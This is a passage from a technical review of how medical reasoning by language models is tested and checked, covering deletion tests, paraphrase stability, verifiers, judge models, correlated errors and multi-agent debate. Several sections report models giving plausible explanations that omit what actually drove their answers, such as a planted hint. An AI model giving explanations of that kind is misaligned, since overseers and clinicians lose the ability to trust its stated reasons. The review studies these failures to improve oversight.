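One of the three paraphrases led the model to answer with a deletion on chromosome 5 instead, which gave a stability score of 0.67. As printed, that paraphrase mentions only "distinct facial features" where the original had a small jaw and a cleft palate, so it may have lost detail the model needed.

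### Results for the six models

Overall, the paper reports that 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when the researchers deleted them. The average score was 0.212 for right answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. The score's rank correlation with self-agreement was −0.466. The researchers conclude that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

| Model | Accuracy | Self-agreement | 1 − self-agreement | Causal Faithfulness Score | Answers unchanged by paraphrase |
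|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The paper's figures aren't fully consistent. The models' 716 right answers average 0.212 and their 184 wrong ones average 0.398, which implies an overall score of 0.25. The six models' scores also average 0.25, but the paper gives the overall score as 0.233. It gives DeepSeek's explanation stability as 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. It gives MiniMax's self-agreement as both 0.91 and 0.93, and calls this the highest of the six although MedGemma's is 0.96. These discrepancies are too small to reverse the main results, but they make the second decimal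 place unreliable.

### Redundant clues and chance

A right answer can stay the same after a clue is deleted because the remaining clues are enough to support it. If the young woman's vignette left out only her vomiting, or only her slight fever, appendicitis would still be the most likely cause of her pain. A sound explanation that cites both findings could score zero on them even if the model used both. This problem is especially likely on MedQA because exam writers usually supply several clues that point to the same answer.

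Redundancy could also explain why scores were lower on easy questions than on hard ones (MiniMax averaged 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones). Many converging clues make a question easy, and deleting any one of them should not change the answer. The researchers instead suggest that models rely more on shortcuts when a question is easy.

Chance is a more serious problem for the correlation. OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in 73% of runs, so even with an unedited question, at least 27% of new samples would on average differ from its original answer. Its faithfulness score is 0.28, so nearly all of its apparent sensitivity to deletion could be noise. Across the six models, 1 − self-agreement averages 0.12, about half of the average faithfulness score. This comparison assumes that the deletion test used the same temperature as the ten runs. The paper does not give that test's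 temperature, and at zero there would be much less noise.

Noise alone would produce a negative correlation between consistency and the faithfulness score. If deletions never affected the answer, a question with the same answer in every run would score 0, while one with a self-agreement of 0.6 would score about 0.4 or higher. The less consistent answers would look more faithful, although the scores would contain no information about the model's reasons.

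Noise would also give wrong answers higher faithfulness scores than right ones, because wrong answers are usually less stable. On LongHealth, Eryılmaz and colleagues measured self-agreement of 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. At those rates, noise would produce faithfulness scores of about 0.06 for right answers and 0.23 for wrong ones. This gap of 0.17 is close to the 0.19 in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, although the models and questions were different.

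The design does not control for redundant cues or random variation in the model's answers. The researchers acknowledge that a deletion can leave redundant cues, and they propose deleting several concepts at once in future work. They do not discuss sampling noise. A simple control would be to repeat the unchanged question as often as the edited ones and subtract the rate at which its answer changes from the rate for the edited questions.

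They found that MiniMax's faithfulness score was only 0.043 where its self-agreement was at least 0.95, which is hard to attribute to chance. Almost no single concept determined these stable answers. It is unknown whether the model ignored the concepts or had several good clues to choose from.

### Agreement between models

The researchers also compared the 15 possible pairs of models. On average, two models gave the same answer to 81.2% of questions, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts on the two lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 11%. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers with an overlap of 9%. The researchers warn that two models with the same answer do not corroborate each other unless their reasons also match.

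That warning is sensible, but these numbers give it little support. When the same model answered the same question ten times, the average overlap between its own lists ranged from about 3% for GLM to 14% for GPT-4o-mini. The 8.8% overlap between models falls within this range, so it does not show that different models reason differently. Some of the mismatch may also come from labels, since "cardiac anomalies" and "single great vessel" could count as two concepts even though they describe the same heart.

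### Deletion tests with better controls

To separate the effect of a deletion from chance, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, sampled 50 replies to each question before and after every deletion. If *P*(*y*) is the share of replies that give answer *y* before the deletion and *P*′(*y*) the share afterwards, the effect of the deleted concept is

effect = Σ *P*′(*y*) ln [*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)].

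The effect is zero if the shares stay the same. If an answer's share fell from 90% to 60% and a second answer gained the difference, the effect would be about 0.31. Matton and colleagues used a statistical model to pool evidence across questions and make the estimates more stable. They then measured how often the explanations implied that each concept had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the estimated effects and these rates, so a model scores well if its explanations cite influential concepts more often than unimportant ones.

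On 30 MedQA questions, the score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates are imprecise, with a 90% interval of 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, calls herself fat and refuses food. Deleting her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it, so a reader who checked only the cited findings would have missed it. The explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

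Repeated sampling helps distinguish the effect of altering a detail from random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't help when other details in the case carry the same information. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several concepts at once.

Newer models' answers also seldom depend on any single finding they cite. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The models had to support each reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question, so that each step had text to delete. When the researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction marker, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. They call this a lower bound on the steps' influence, because deleting steps one at a time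 misses their combined effects.

They also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and took this as likely evidence that the reasons were unfaithful. For ChatGPT-5, however, the correction rate is based on only eight wrong answers. A wrong answer that the model gives in barely half of its samples could also become right by chance, and the paper doesn't describe a control that reran the unchanged question.

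Adding a false hint gave a clearer result. When the prompt named a wrong option as correct, between 72% and 82% of answers switched to it. Neither redundant clues nor chance can explain so many switches to one particular wrong option. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases with a wrong hint, but ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. A model might reasonably treat a hint in its prompt as an instruction, but an explanation that omits the hint hides what determined the answer.

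### Irrelevant details and new wording

Small models are much more easily distracted than large ones. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to diagnose 512 MedQA cases with the answer options removed. One version of the cases had ten irrelevant sentences scattered through each case, and another was rewritten in the style of informal speech. Clinicians reviewed a random tenth of the edited cases and found no change in the medical content. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for four of the models.

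| Model | Original case | Ten irrelevant sentences | Rewritten case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 29.5% | 35.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7% | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 70.5% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% |

The drops for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were small enough to be chance, but Llama's 9.4-point drop was not. The meaning of the added sentences caused it. When Cai and colleagues replaced those sentences with blank characters of the same length, Llama's accuracy did not fall.

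In one case, a man's kidneys fail two weeks after doctors pass a catheter into his heart. The likely cause is cholesterol that the catheter dislodged from an artery wall. The altered case adds a sentence about his new granite countertops. Llama diagnosed a kidney crisis from scleroderma, a disease that hardens connective tissue, and blamed silica in the granite. Silica dust is a real risk factor for scleroderma, but it has no bearing on this patient because choosing a countertop does not expose anyone to much of it.

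Shuffling the options also affected small models most. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) selected questions from four medical benchmarks that groups of models had all answered correctly. They took each model's answer from a vote over five samples, so any change was less likely to be due to chance. Large models mostly kept their answers, while small ones often changed theirs, as GPT-4.1 did on Ding's science questions.

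### Removing the correct option

Accuracy drops most when the correct answer is removed from the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 68 MedQA questions, after a clinician confirmed that no remaining option was correct. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model reasoning through the problem should not lose accuracy, because the medicine is the same.

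A model may also avoid "none" options because of their wording, so this reading is only partly right. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct option from difficult published cases and varied the label of the alternative. GPT-5.2 chose the alternative in about half of the cases when it was labelled "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it picked a wrong diagnosis. If it had firmly ruled out every diagnosis on the list, the label should have made little difference. A low score on this test therefore reflects some mixture of poor reasoning and reluctance to abstain.

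Either way, the error matters in practice, because a doctor's list of possible diagnoses may not contain the right one. Wen and colleagues found that the problem was worse when the prompt told the model to reply "none of the above" if no option fitted, but didn't list it as an option. On questions they had originally answered correctly, most models then gave that reply less than 40% of the time.

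### Errors that survive every version

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these edits. It tested 11 models on seven versions of each question from three sets of medical exam questions. The versions were the original, one without options, one with the correct option always in position D, one that asked for all the incorrect options, two that changed or removed the option labels, and one that replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options".

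GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% accuracy over the seven versions but answered only 58.0% of questions correctly in all seven. Its accuracy was 64.1% when the correct option was missing and above 80% in every other version. Some of the inconsistency is probably due to chance, because Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version only once.

The same data allow a rough estimate of how often errors went undetected across all versions. The share of questions with the same wrong answer all seven times equals the share with seven matching answers minus the share with seven right answers.

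| Model | Same answer in all seven versions | Right in all seven | Same wrong answer in all seven | Share of stable answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 62.8% | 58.0% | 4.8% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.2% | 54.1% | 7.1% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 45.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.8% | 35.8% | 4.0% | 10% |

The subtraction may slightly understate these errors, because a free-text answer that matched no option could count as right but not as consistent. But some apparent errors may be faults in the answer key. The seven versions did not include a full paraphrase of the vignette, which might have exposed a few more errors.

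Rewording is best at detecting errors that depend on presentation, such as a preference for one position in the list. Cocchieri and colleagues found a related dependence when they removed the questions and left only the options. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B still chose correctly about 35% to 50% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, but their answers were very unstable across versions. A false medical belief is less likely to depend on wording, so the model that recommended epinephrine for hereditary angioedema could make the same mistake however the vignette described the swelling.

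Changing a decisive finding can expose errors that rewording misses. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes MamaBench, a test from a single medical specialty with pairs of vignettes that differ in one detail. That detail changes the correct diagnosis, so a model that gives the same diagnosis for both must be wrong at least once. Redundant clues can't justify the unchanged diagnosis, but someone with medical knowledge has to write the pairs.

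A model can also respond to such a change for a bad reason. Suppose we raise the young woman's temperature in the case from 37.8 °C to 38.2 °C, and the model changes its diagnosis from gastroenteritis to appendicitis. The switch is good evidence that the model uses its rule about temperature, but it does not show that the rule is false.

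## Checking the reasoning with the same model or another

A reader who knows medicine can reject the rule about temperature without testing it on an edited vignette. The cheapest way to get such a review is to use another language model, or the same one in a new conversation. Developers also train small models to look for errors and build systems in which several models critique each other's output. All of these checks miss a false premise if the model doing the checking has learned the same error as the model that wrote it.

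### Self-review

Many automated systems have a model write an answer and then check it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested how well writing and checking agree in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked a model to write something with a given property, then asked the same model whether the text had it. The tests covered 491 concepts that the models had identified in questions from five benchmarks on general reasoning, medicine, finance and other professional work.

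Four of the twelve tests concern explanations. Each review is a yes-or-no question, so chance is 50%. The researchers' score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| What the model had to write | Score, average of ten models | Equivalent share of texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct reasoning | 0.66 | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 0.58 | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 0.79 | 90% |
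| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | −0.08 | 46% |

Models recognised their own incomplete explanations only about half the time, no better than chance. This result is hard to interpret because "incomplete" is a vague standard. The models were instructed to leave out a key step, so that an expert who read only the explanation could not be sure of the answer. In the prompt's example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the "incomplete" explanation is that only 11 is not divisible by 2 or 3. But that explanation is sufficient, because it rules out the other three numbers. A model that wrote a similar explanation and then judged it complete would be right, yet the test would count it as inconsistent.

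The consistent reply is also "yes" in all four tests, so a model that always agreed would score perfectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree. That tendency may be why GPT-4o recognised all of its deliberately flawed explanations, while the newer and stronger GPT-5 recognised only about half.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can catch its unintended errors, because a model that writes a flawed explanation on request can usually produce the correct reasoning too. If a model wrongly rules out appendicitis because a patient's temperature is below 38 °C, it is likely to repeat the mistake when it reviews its work. Repeating the review may not help either. When the researchers reran 200 of their tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs matched the most common result. Eryılmaz and colleagues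 found that making a model check its work several times slightly lowered its accuracy.

In the same study, Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with real mistakes, using MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of realistic vignettes with errors that models had made and physicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they measured how many of the relevant mistakes the model reproduced. After they adjusted for MedQA accuracy, the more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes (p = 0.036). By their fitted formula, if a model with a consistency of 0.5 reproduced 30% of the mistakes, one with a consistency of 0.8 and the same accuracy would reproduce about 37%.

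The data are observational and cover only ten models. Another difference between the models, such as a tendency to agree, could explain both the consistency and the mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict how many mistakes the model reproduced on that concept (p = 0.66), so a hospital that uses one model cannot rely on these scores to find the model's weakest topics. The link between consistency and mistakes across models also became much weaker when the researchers left out the test of incomplete reasoning, which is the hardest of the four tests to interpret.

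### What a separate verifier receives and returns

Models that judge text tend to favour their own, according to earlier studies that Mancoridis and Hitzig cite. Using a different model to check the reasoning at least avoids this bias.

A verifier is a model that judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. Its input must include at least the question and the explanation. Some verifiers return one score for the whole explanation, which is enough to choose between answers. A step-level verifier, usually called a process reward model, scores every step, so it can show where the reasoning goes wrong.

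Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, built a step-level verifier from Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the question, some passages from medical texts and the explanation, which has a marker after each step. At each marker, the verifier computes a probability that the step is correct. If *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the probabilities for the *k* steps, then

score of the explanation = min(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ).

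Suppose a verifier scores each step of the gastroenteritis reply, giving 0.99 to "she has vomited twice", 0.70 to "vomiting points to the stomach", 0.10 to "a temperature below 38 °C excludes appendicitis" and 0.40 to "she can go home". The lowest score is 0.10, while the average is a less alarming 0.55. Using the lowest score suits medicine, where one false step can cause harm, but it penalises long explanations because each extra step is another chance of a low score.

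To train such a verifier, developers need many reasoning steps labeled correct or incorrect. Physicians can label them, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model continue the reasoning several times from each step. The step is then labeled correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, or scored by the share of continuations that do.

Yun and colleagues object that a sound early step can get a bad label because the continuations go wrong later. The method can also label a false step correct. It would probably do so in the invented vignette, where the false rule that a negative pregnancy test excludes every gynaecological cause leads to the right diagnosis, appendicitis.

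The researchers had a large language model label each reasoning step, rather than basing the labels on continuations. They expected its labels to be more accurate because it was given the right answer and passages from medical texts. The training data cost less than $20. But the verifier learns from another model's labels, so it can also learn that model's mistakes.

Yun and colleagues used the verifier to choose among 64 explanations per question. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B alone answered 70.9% of questions correctly. Picking the answer with the highest-scoring explanation gave 76.8%. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all the explanations for each answer, gave 79.2%. The verifier accounts for only part of these gains, because the researchers also further trained the model that wrote the explanations, and the weighted vote includes the effect of voting.

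Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, tested a verifier both with and without voting, using 64 explanations per question. Weighting the votes by their own verifier's scores raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over a plain vote across all six combinations of three models and two question sets. Using the verifier alone to pick the best explanation did worse than a plain vote in five of the six.

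### Judges that grade against experts' criteria

Some medical judge models check replies against written criteria. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 2,500 open-ended cases in Chinese, each with 30 criteria for a good reply. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, then decides whether the reply meets that criterion. One of their judges is an 8-billion-parameter model that a hospital could run on its own computers. They trained it on about 33,700 decisions, some from pairs of physicians who had agreed and some from a larger language model.

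They compared three judges with physicians on 285 cases, using replies from 15 models. Their measure was based on F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of positive decisions that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of true positives that the judge finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

They calculated F1 once for "met" and once for "not met" and averaged the two.

| Judge | Agreement with physicians (average F1) |
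|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.815 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.775 |
| Trained 8B judge | 0.765 |

The small judge came close to GPT-5.1, and the newer GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4.1. The agreement is good, but checking a reply against written criteria is much easier than finding an error unaided. If a criterion for the young woman's case required an urgent ultrasound, the judge would only have to check whether the reply recommended one. The criterion would also expose an omission that is hard to spot in ordinary review. But the clinicians supplied most of the medical knowledge when they wrote the criteria, and nobody will have written 30 criteria for a new patient.

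A judge model may also disagree with the reference answer because that answer is wrong. Warner and colleagues used two judge models for most of the open-ended tests in *Medmarks* and noticed that some newer models could correct poor reference answers. This ability is useful for finding faulty answer keys.

### Finding planted errors

Researchers often measure unaided checking by planting errors in otherwise correct text, so that they know where the errors are. MEDEC, one of the benchmarks in *Medmarks*, does this with clinical notes, which a model has to analyse and correct. Other benchmarks use answers to research questions or step-by-step reasoning.

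Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, started with 10,000 questions about biomedical research and their correct answers. A small Qwen model wrote a wrong answer to each, close to the right one in wording and within 10% of its length. Three other small models were then asked to pick the more accurate of the two answers. The researchers called a wrong answer "hard" if all three models picked it and "easy" if only one did. A second check removed wrong answers that meant the same as the right one.

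The detector received a question and one answer, and had to classify the answer as false or not. GPT-4o performed best of the models tested.

| Wrong answers | GPT-4o, F1 without source text | GPT-4o, F1 with source text |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.844 | 0.947 |
| Medium | 0.758 | 0.880 |
| Hard | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| All | 0.737 | 0.877 |

If half of the answers were wrong, a program that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. GPT-4o scored below that on hard items, as did the smaller general-purpose models on all items, with an average of 0.533. Every general-purpose model did better when given the source text, which contains the information needed to answer the question. This suggests that missing knowledge caused many of the failures.

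Accuracy also varied with the type of error. A small Qwen model used as the detector was 77% accurate on invented evidence but only 54% accurate on answers that left out essential information. GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.795 when it was allowed to reply "not sure", but it then gave a definite verdict on only about a third of the questions.

All the detectors in *MedHallu* date from early 2025 or before. *MedPRMBench* provides scores for newer models and tests individual reasoning steps. Zheng, Wang and colleagues collected 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and an altered copy. Language models made the alterations, such as deleting a prerequisite step, removing a safety check or changing a number, and 86 physicians reviewed them. In one altered chain, the fifth step contains an invented result for a tumour marker and later steps rely on it, but the final diagnosis is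 still correct.

The researchers asked general models to label every step as correct or erroneous and compared them with two specialised verifiers, one from Yun and colleagues and the other Qwen3-8B after training on 6,870 similar questions. The overall score is the average of the F1 scores for erroneous and correct steps. Percentages marked "about" are estimates calculated from that score and the share of errors flagged.

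| Model | Erroneous steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | about 26% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | about 31% | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | about 15% | 63.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 86% | 84% | 39.0 |
| Med-PRM verifier | 84% | about 60% | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on this benchmark | 76% | 5% | 86.6 |

QwQ-32B flagged more errors than GPT-5.4, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Ranking models only by the share of errors caught would put QwQ-32B first. The Med-PRM verifier had a similar problem, but it could still be useful for choosing among 64 explanations, because that requires only that better explanations tend to score higher.

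The false alarms in the table come from chains that also contain real errors. The trained Qwen3-8B flagged 5% of the correct steps in these altered chains, but it raised a false alarm in only 2% of error-free chains. Many of its false alarms therefore probably fall on steps near a real error, where they do less harm. The same might be true of GPT-5.4, in which case its 26% would overstate how often it flags sound reasoning.

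Omissions remained the hardest errors to catch. The trained verifier flagged 98% of the steps with altered numbers and 97% of those that dismissed alternatives, but only 53% of the steps affected by a missing prerequisite and 69% of those affected by a missing safety check. Adding training examples of missing safety checks raised detection of that type by 20 points but slightly increased false alarms.

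### Errors that nobody planted

A planted error differs from one that a model makes unprompted because the text around it usually comes from a correct explanation and may contradict it. When a model reasons from a false premise of its own, the later steps tend to follow from that premise, as in the hereditary angioedema case, where every step towards epinephrine was consistent. Benchmark designers also choose which errors to plant and how many. More than a third of the steps in the altered chains of *MedPRMBench* are wrong, a much higher share than a clinician would expect from a good model.

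A detector trained on planted errors may also learn how they were made. The training and test errors in *MedPRMBench* came from the same procedure, which helps to explain why an 8-billion-parameter verifier built on Qwen beat GPT-5.4. On PRMBench, a set of mostly mathematical reasoning problems, that verifier found only 24.7% of erroneous steps. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on the medical benchmark (87.2) but much lower than the Qwen version on two sets of mathematical problems. Moving from medicine to mathematics is a severe test, and these results do not show how either version would do on clinical errors that models make unprompted. They do show that a high score on familiar errors is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. Zheng, Wang and colleagues list the reliance on constructed errors as a limitation.

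A step-level verifier for clinical notes written by language models showed a similar contrast (Wang, 2025). It distinguished correct notes from ones containing errors with 98.8% accuracy, but picked the note that physicians preferred with only 56.2% accuracy. Physicians may prefer a note for its style or emphasis, so the second task does not test only error detection.

The largest test on naturally occurring errors used text written by people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had Qwen3 check 95,582 radiology reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists had found at least one error in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the error-free reports.

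These were all errors that a reader can find in the report itself, such as "left" in one place and "right" in another, or a fracture in the description but not in the conclusion. Neither the radiologists nor the model saw the scans, so a report that consistently described the wrong finding would count as correct. Among these errors, those of interpretation were harder to detect than factual slips. F1 was 0.83 for contradictions between the description and the conclusion, 0.89 for omissions and at least 0.94 for each kind of factual slip.

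On 300 reports that all contained errors, the model found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while three radiologists managed 45% to 67%. The researchers had chosen Qwen3 over four other models partly on reports from the same hospital, which could slightly inflate its results. At a second hospital, the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 0.94. Language models are evidently good at comparing one part of a text with another. Applied to a model's explanation, such a comparison would catch the trace that identifies the right cause and then gives the wrong letter, but not the false rule about temperature.

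### Why the second model's errors matter

A second model catches an error only if it does not make the same one. Suppose a clinic has two models that each get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, such as whether to admit a patient. It acts on the first model's answer unless the second disagrees, in which case a doctor decides. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *φ* is the correlation between the models' errors, then

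share of decisions that both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *φ* √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

If each answer has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09*φ*, where *φ* is the correlation between the two errors. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so comparing them can't flag these errors for the doctor.

| Correlation between errors | First model's errors, per 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers flagged |
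|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 72 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 18 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The second model is equally accurate in every row, but its value as a check ranges from excellent to none. In every row with any flags, half the flags are correct, so a doctor reviewing the disagreements could not tell how many errors the models share. A second model that never erred would catch all 100 errors, but then the clinic should use that model instead of the first.

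Adding more models has the same limit. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from a misconception that every available model shares, and each additional model independently catches 90% of the other 60. One additional model leaves 46 errors, two leave about 41, and adding more can't bring the total below 40.

Evidence is mixed on whether different models make the same mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite Goel and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2025, not the group that wrote mARC-QA) as showing that leading models often make highly correlated mistakes and arrive at similar faulty reasoning. But Tan and colleagues found that one model shared only 9.6% of another's repeated errors on short factual questions, which is why their cross-model probe worked. That percentage counts only cases where both models made the same error in every sample, so it understates how often the second model would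 be wrong where the first was.

Neither finding gives a value of *φ* for two current models on clinical vignettes. A hospital can estimate *φ* for its own pair of models by running both on past cases with known outcomes and counting how often both are wrong. These should include the kinds of cases the hospital expects to see, because two models might share few errors on common infections but many on rare genetic diseases.

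The same reasoning applies to a verifier that only scores steps. If it also treats a temperature below 38 °C as ruling out appendicitis, it will give that step a high score. In a weighted vote, seven gastroenteritis explanations that score 0.2 each lose to three appendicitis explanations that score 0.9 each, by 1.4 to 2.7. If the verifier makes the same error and gives the seven 0.8 each, gastroenteritis wins by 5.6 to 2.7.

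### Specialist agents that verify themselves

Some systems try to get varied opinions from one model by giving it different roles. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) describes a system in which four copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own instructions, play a lung specialist, a cardiologist, a neurologist and a gastroenterologist. Each copy, called an agent, answers the question, explains its answer and states its confidence.

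The system then verifies each explanation in two phases. As in Farquhar and colleagues' check of individual statements, the model turns the main claims into questions, here four, and answers them without seeing the explanation. It then answers them again with the explanation in view. If *C* is the agent's stated confidence and *I* the share of questions on which the two answers conflict, the agent's new confidence is

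*S* = *C*(1 − *I*).

An agent with a confidence of 0.9 and one conflict in four would get 0.675. The system adds up *S* for each answer option and picks the one with the highest total.

If the model rejected the rule about temperature at first but accepted it when shown the explanation, the conflict would show that the model can recognize the rule as false. However, the program detects conflicts by counting shared words. "A temperature below 38 °C excludes appendicitis" and "a temperature below 38 °C does not exclude appendicitis" share enough words to count as consistent, so the program would miss the contradiction. And if the model had firmly learned the false rule, it would accept it both times.

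Martinez tested each part of the system separately. The baseline was the lung specialist alone. The results for 250 MedQA questions were as follows.

| System | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54.4% | 0.574 | 0.355 |
| One agent with verification | 54.4% | 0.556 | 0.178 |
| Four agents | 57.2% | 0.587 | 0.336 |
| Four agents with verification | 59.2% | 0.630 | 0.091 |

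Verification greatly improved calibration, mainly by lowering the confidence scores. The single agent's mean confidence fell from 90% to 42%, much closer to its accuracy. But verification on its own reduced the AUROC on three of the four question sets Martinez tried. On the fourth, which had only 100 questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.537 to 0.678.

The full system's 0.630 is still a weak signal, and with 250 questions the gain over 0.574 could be due to chance. The system also took 833 minutes to run all the questions on a single computer, or more than three minutes per question, compared with 116 minutes for one agent.

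Martinez used only questions on which the four agents had initially disagreed. This makes the test harder in one way, since easy questions cannot raise the score. But it also leaves out every question on which all four agents made the same mistake. Such errors may be common because the agents are one model playing four roles and share the same training, and the reported AUROC does not cover them.

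### Debate

In a debate, agents read each other's answers and then revise their own. Designers hope a sound argument will persuade the agents that were wrong, but agreement afterward may mean only that the agents stopped objecting. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with three agents that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat with symptoms. One says the drug stimulates a receptor that speeds up the heart, another says it blocks a receptor that slows the heart, and the third says it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second explanation is right, but a vote would show perfect agreement.

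Wang and Yang ran three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on 500 MedQA questions and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which offers more answer options. The copies answered independently, read each other's replies and answered again. When copies chose the same final answer, a program split their explanations into steps and matched each step with the most similar one in another copy's explanation. It then measured how similar the matched steps were and how many contradicted each other.

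| Questions and stage | Similarity of reasoning | Contradictory steps |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, before debate | 0.801 | 10.4% |
| MedQA, after debate | 0.787 | 3.5% |
| MedThink-Bench, before debate | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, after debate | 0.769 | 5.4% |

After the debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was also less alike. Wang and Yang suggest that, under pressure to revise, agents delete disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones, or adopt another agent's answer without its reasoning. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on MedQA and did not change on MedThink-Bench. On MedThink-Bench, the debating agents' explanations also covered a smaller share of the experts' key reasoning points, 8.6 percentage points less than the explanations of agents that voted without debating.

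The fall in contradictions may not be real. These measures exclude questions on which no two agents agree, and the share of such questions in MedQA rose from 0.4% before the debate to 15.2% after it. When the researchers assumed the worst about the excluded questions, debate produced more contradictions than independent voting, 18.2% against 10.8%.

The decline in similarity is also small on MedQA. On an overall measure of alignment that combines similarity and contradictions, debate was no different from independent voting on MedQA but worse on MedThink-Bench. The decline in similarity was much larger when Wang and Yang repeated the MedThink-Bench test with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions. They report that their conclusion about alignment holds under the same worst-case assumption. But that assumption gives the missing questions a low alignment score, which can only strengthen the conclusion,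 so a proper test would give them a high score instead.

The proposed remedy, the Grounded Debate Protocol, changes only the instructions to the agents. Each step must make a single claim that could be shown false and name a medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. In the second round, each agent must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent and give a reason. An agent may change its answer only if it sees stronger grounds or finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

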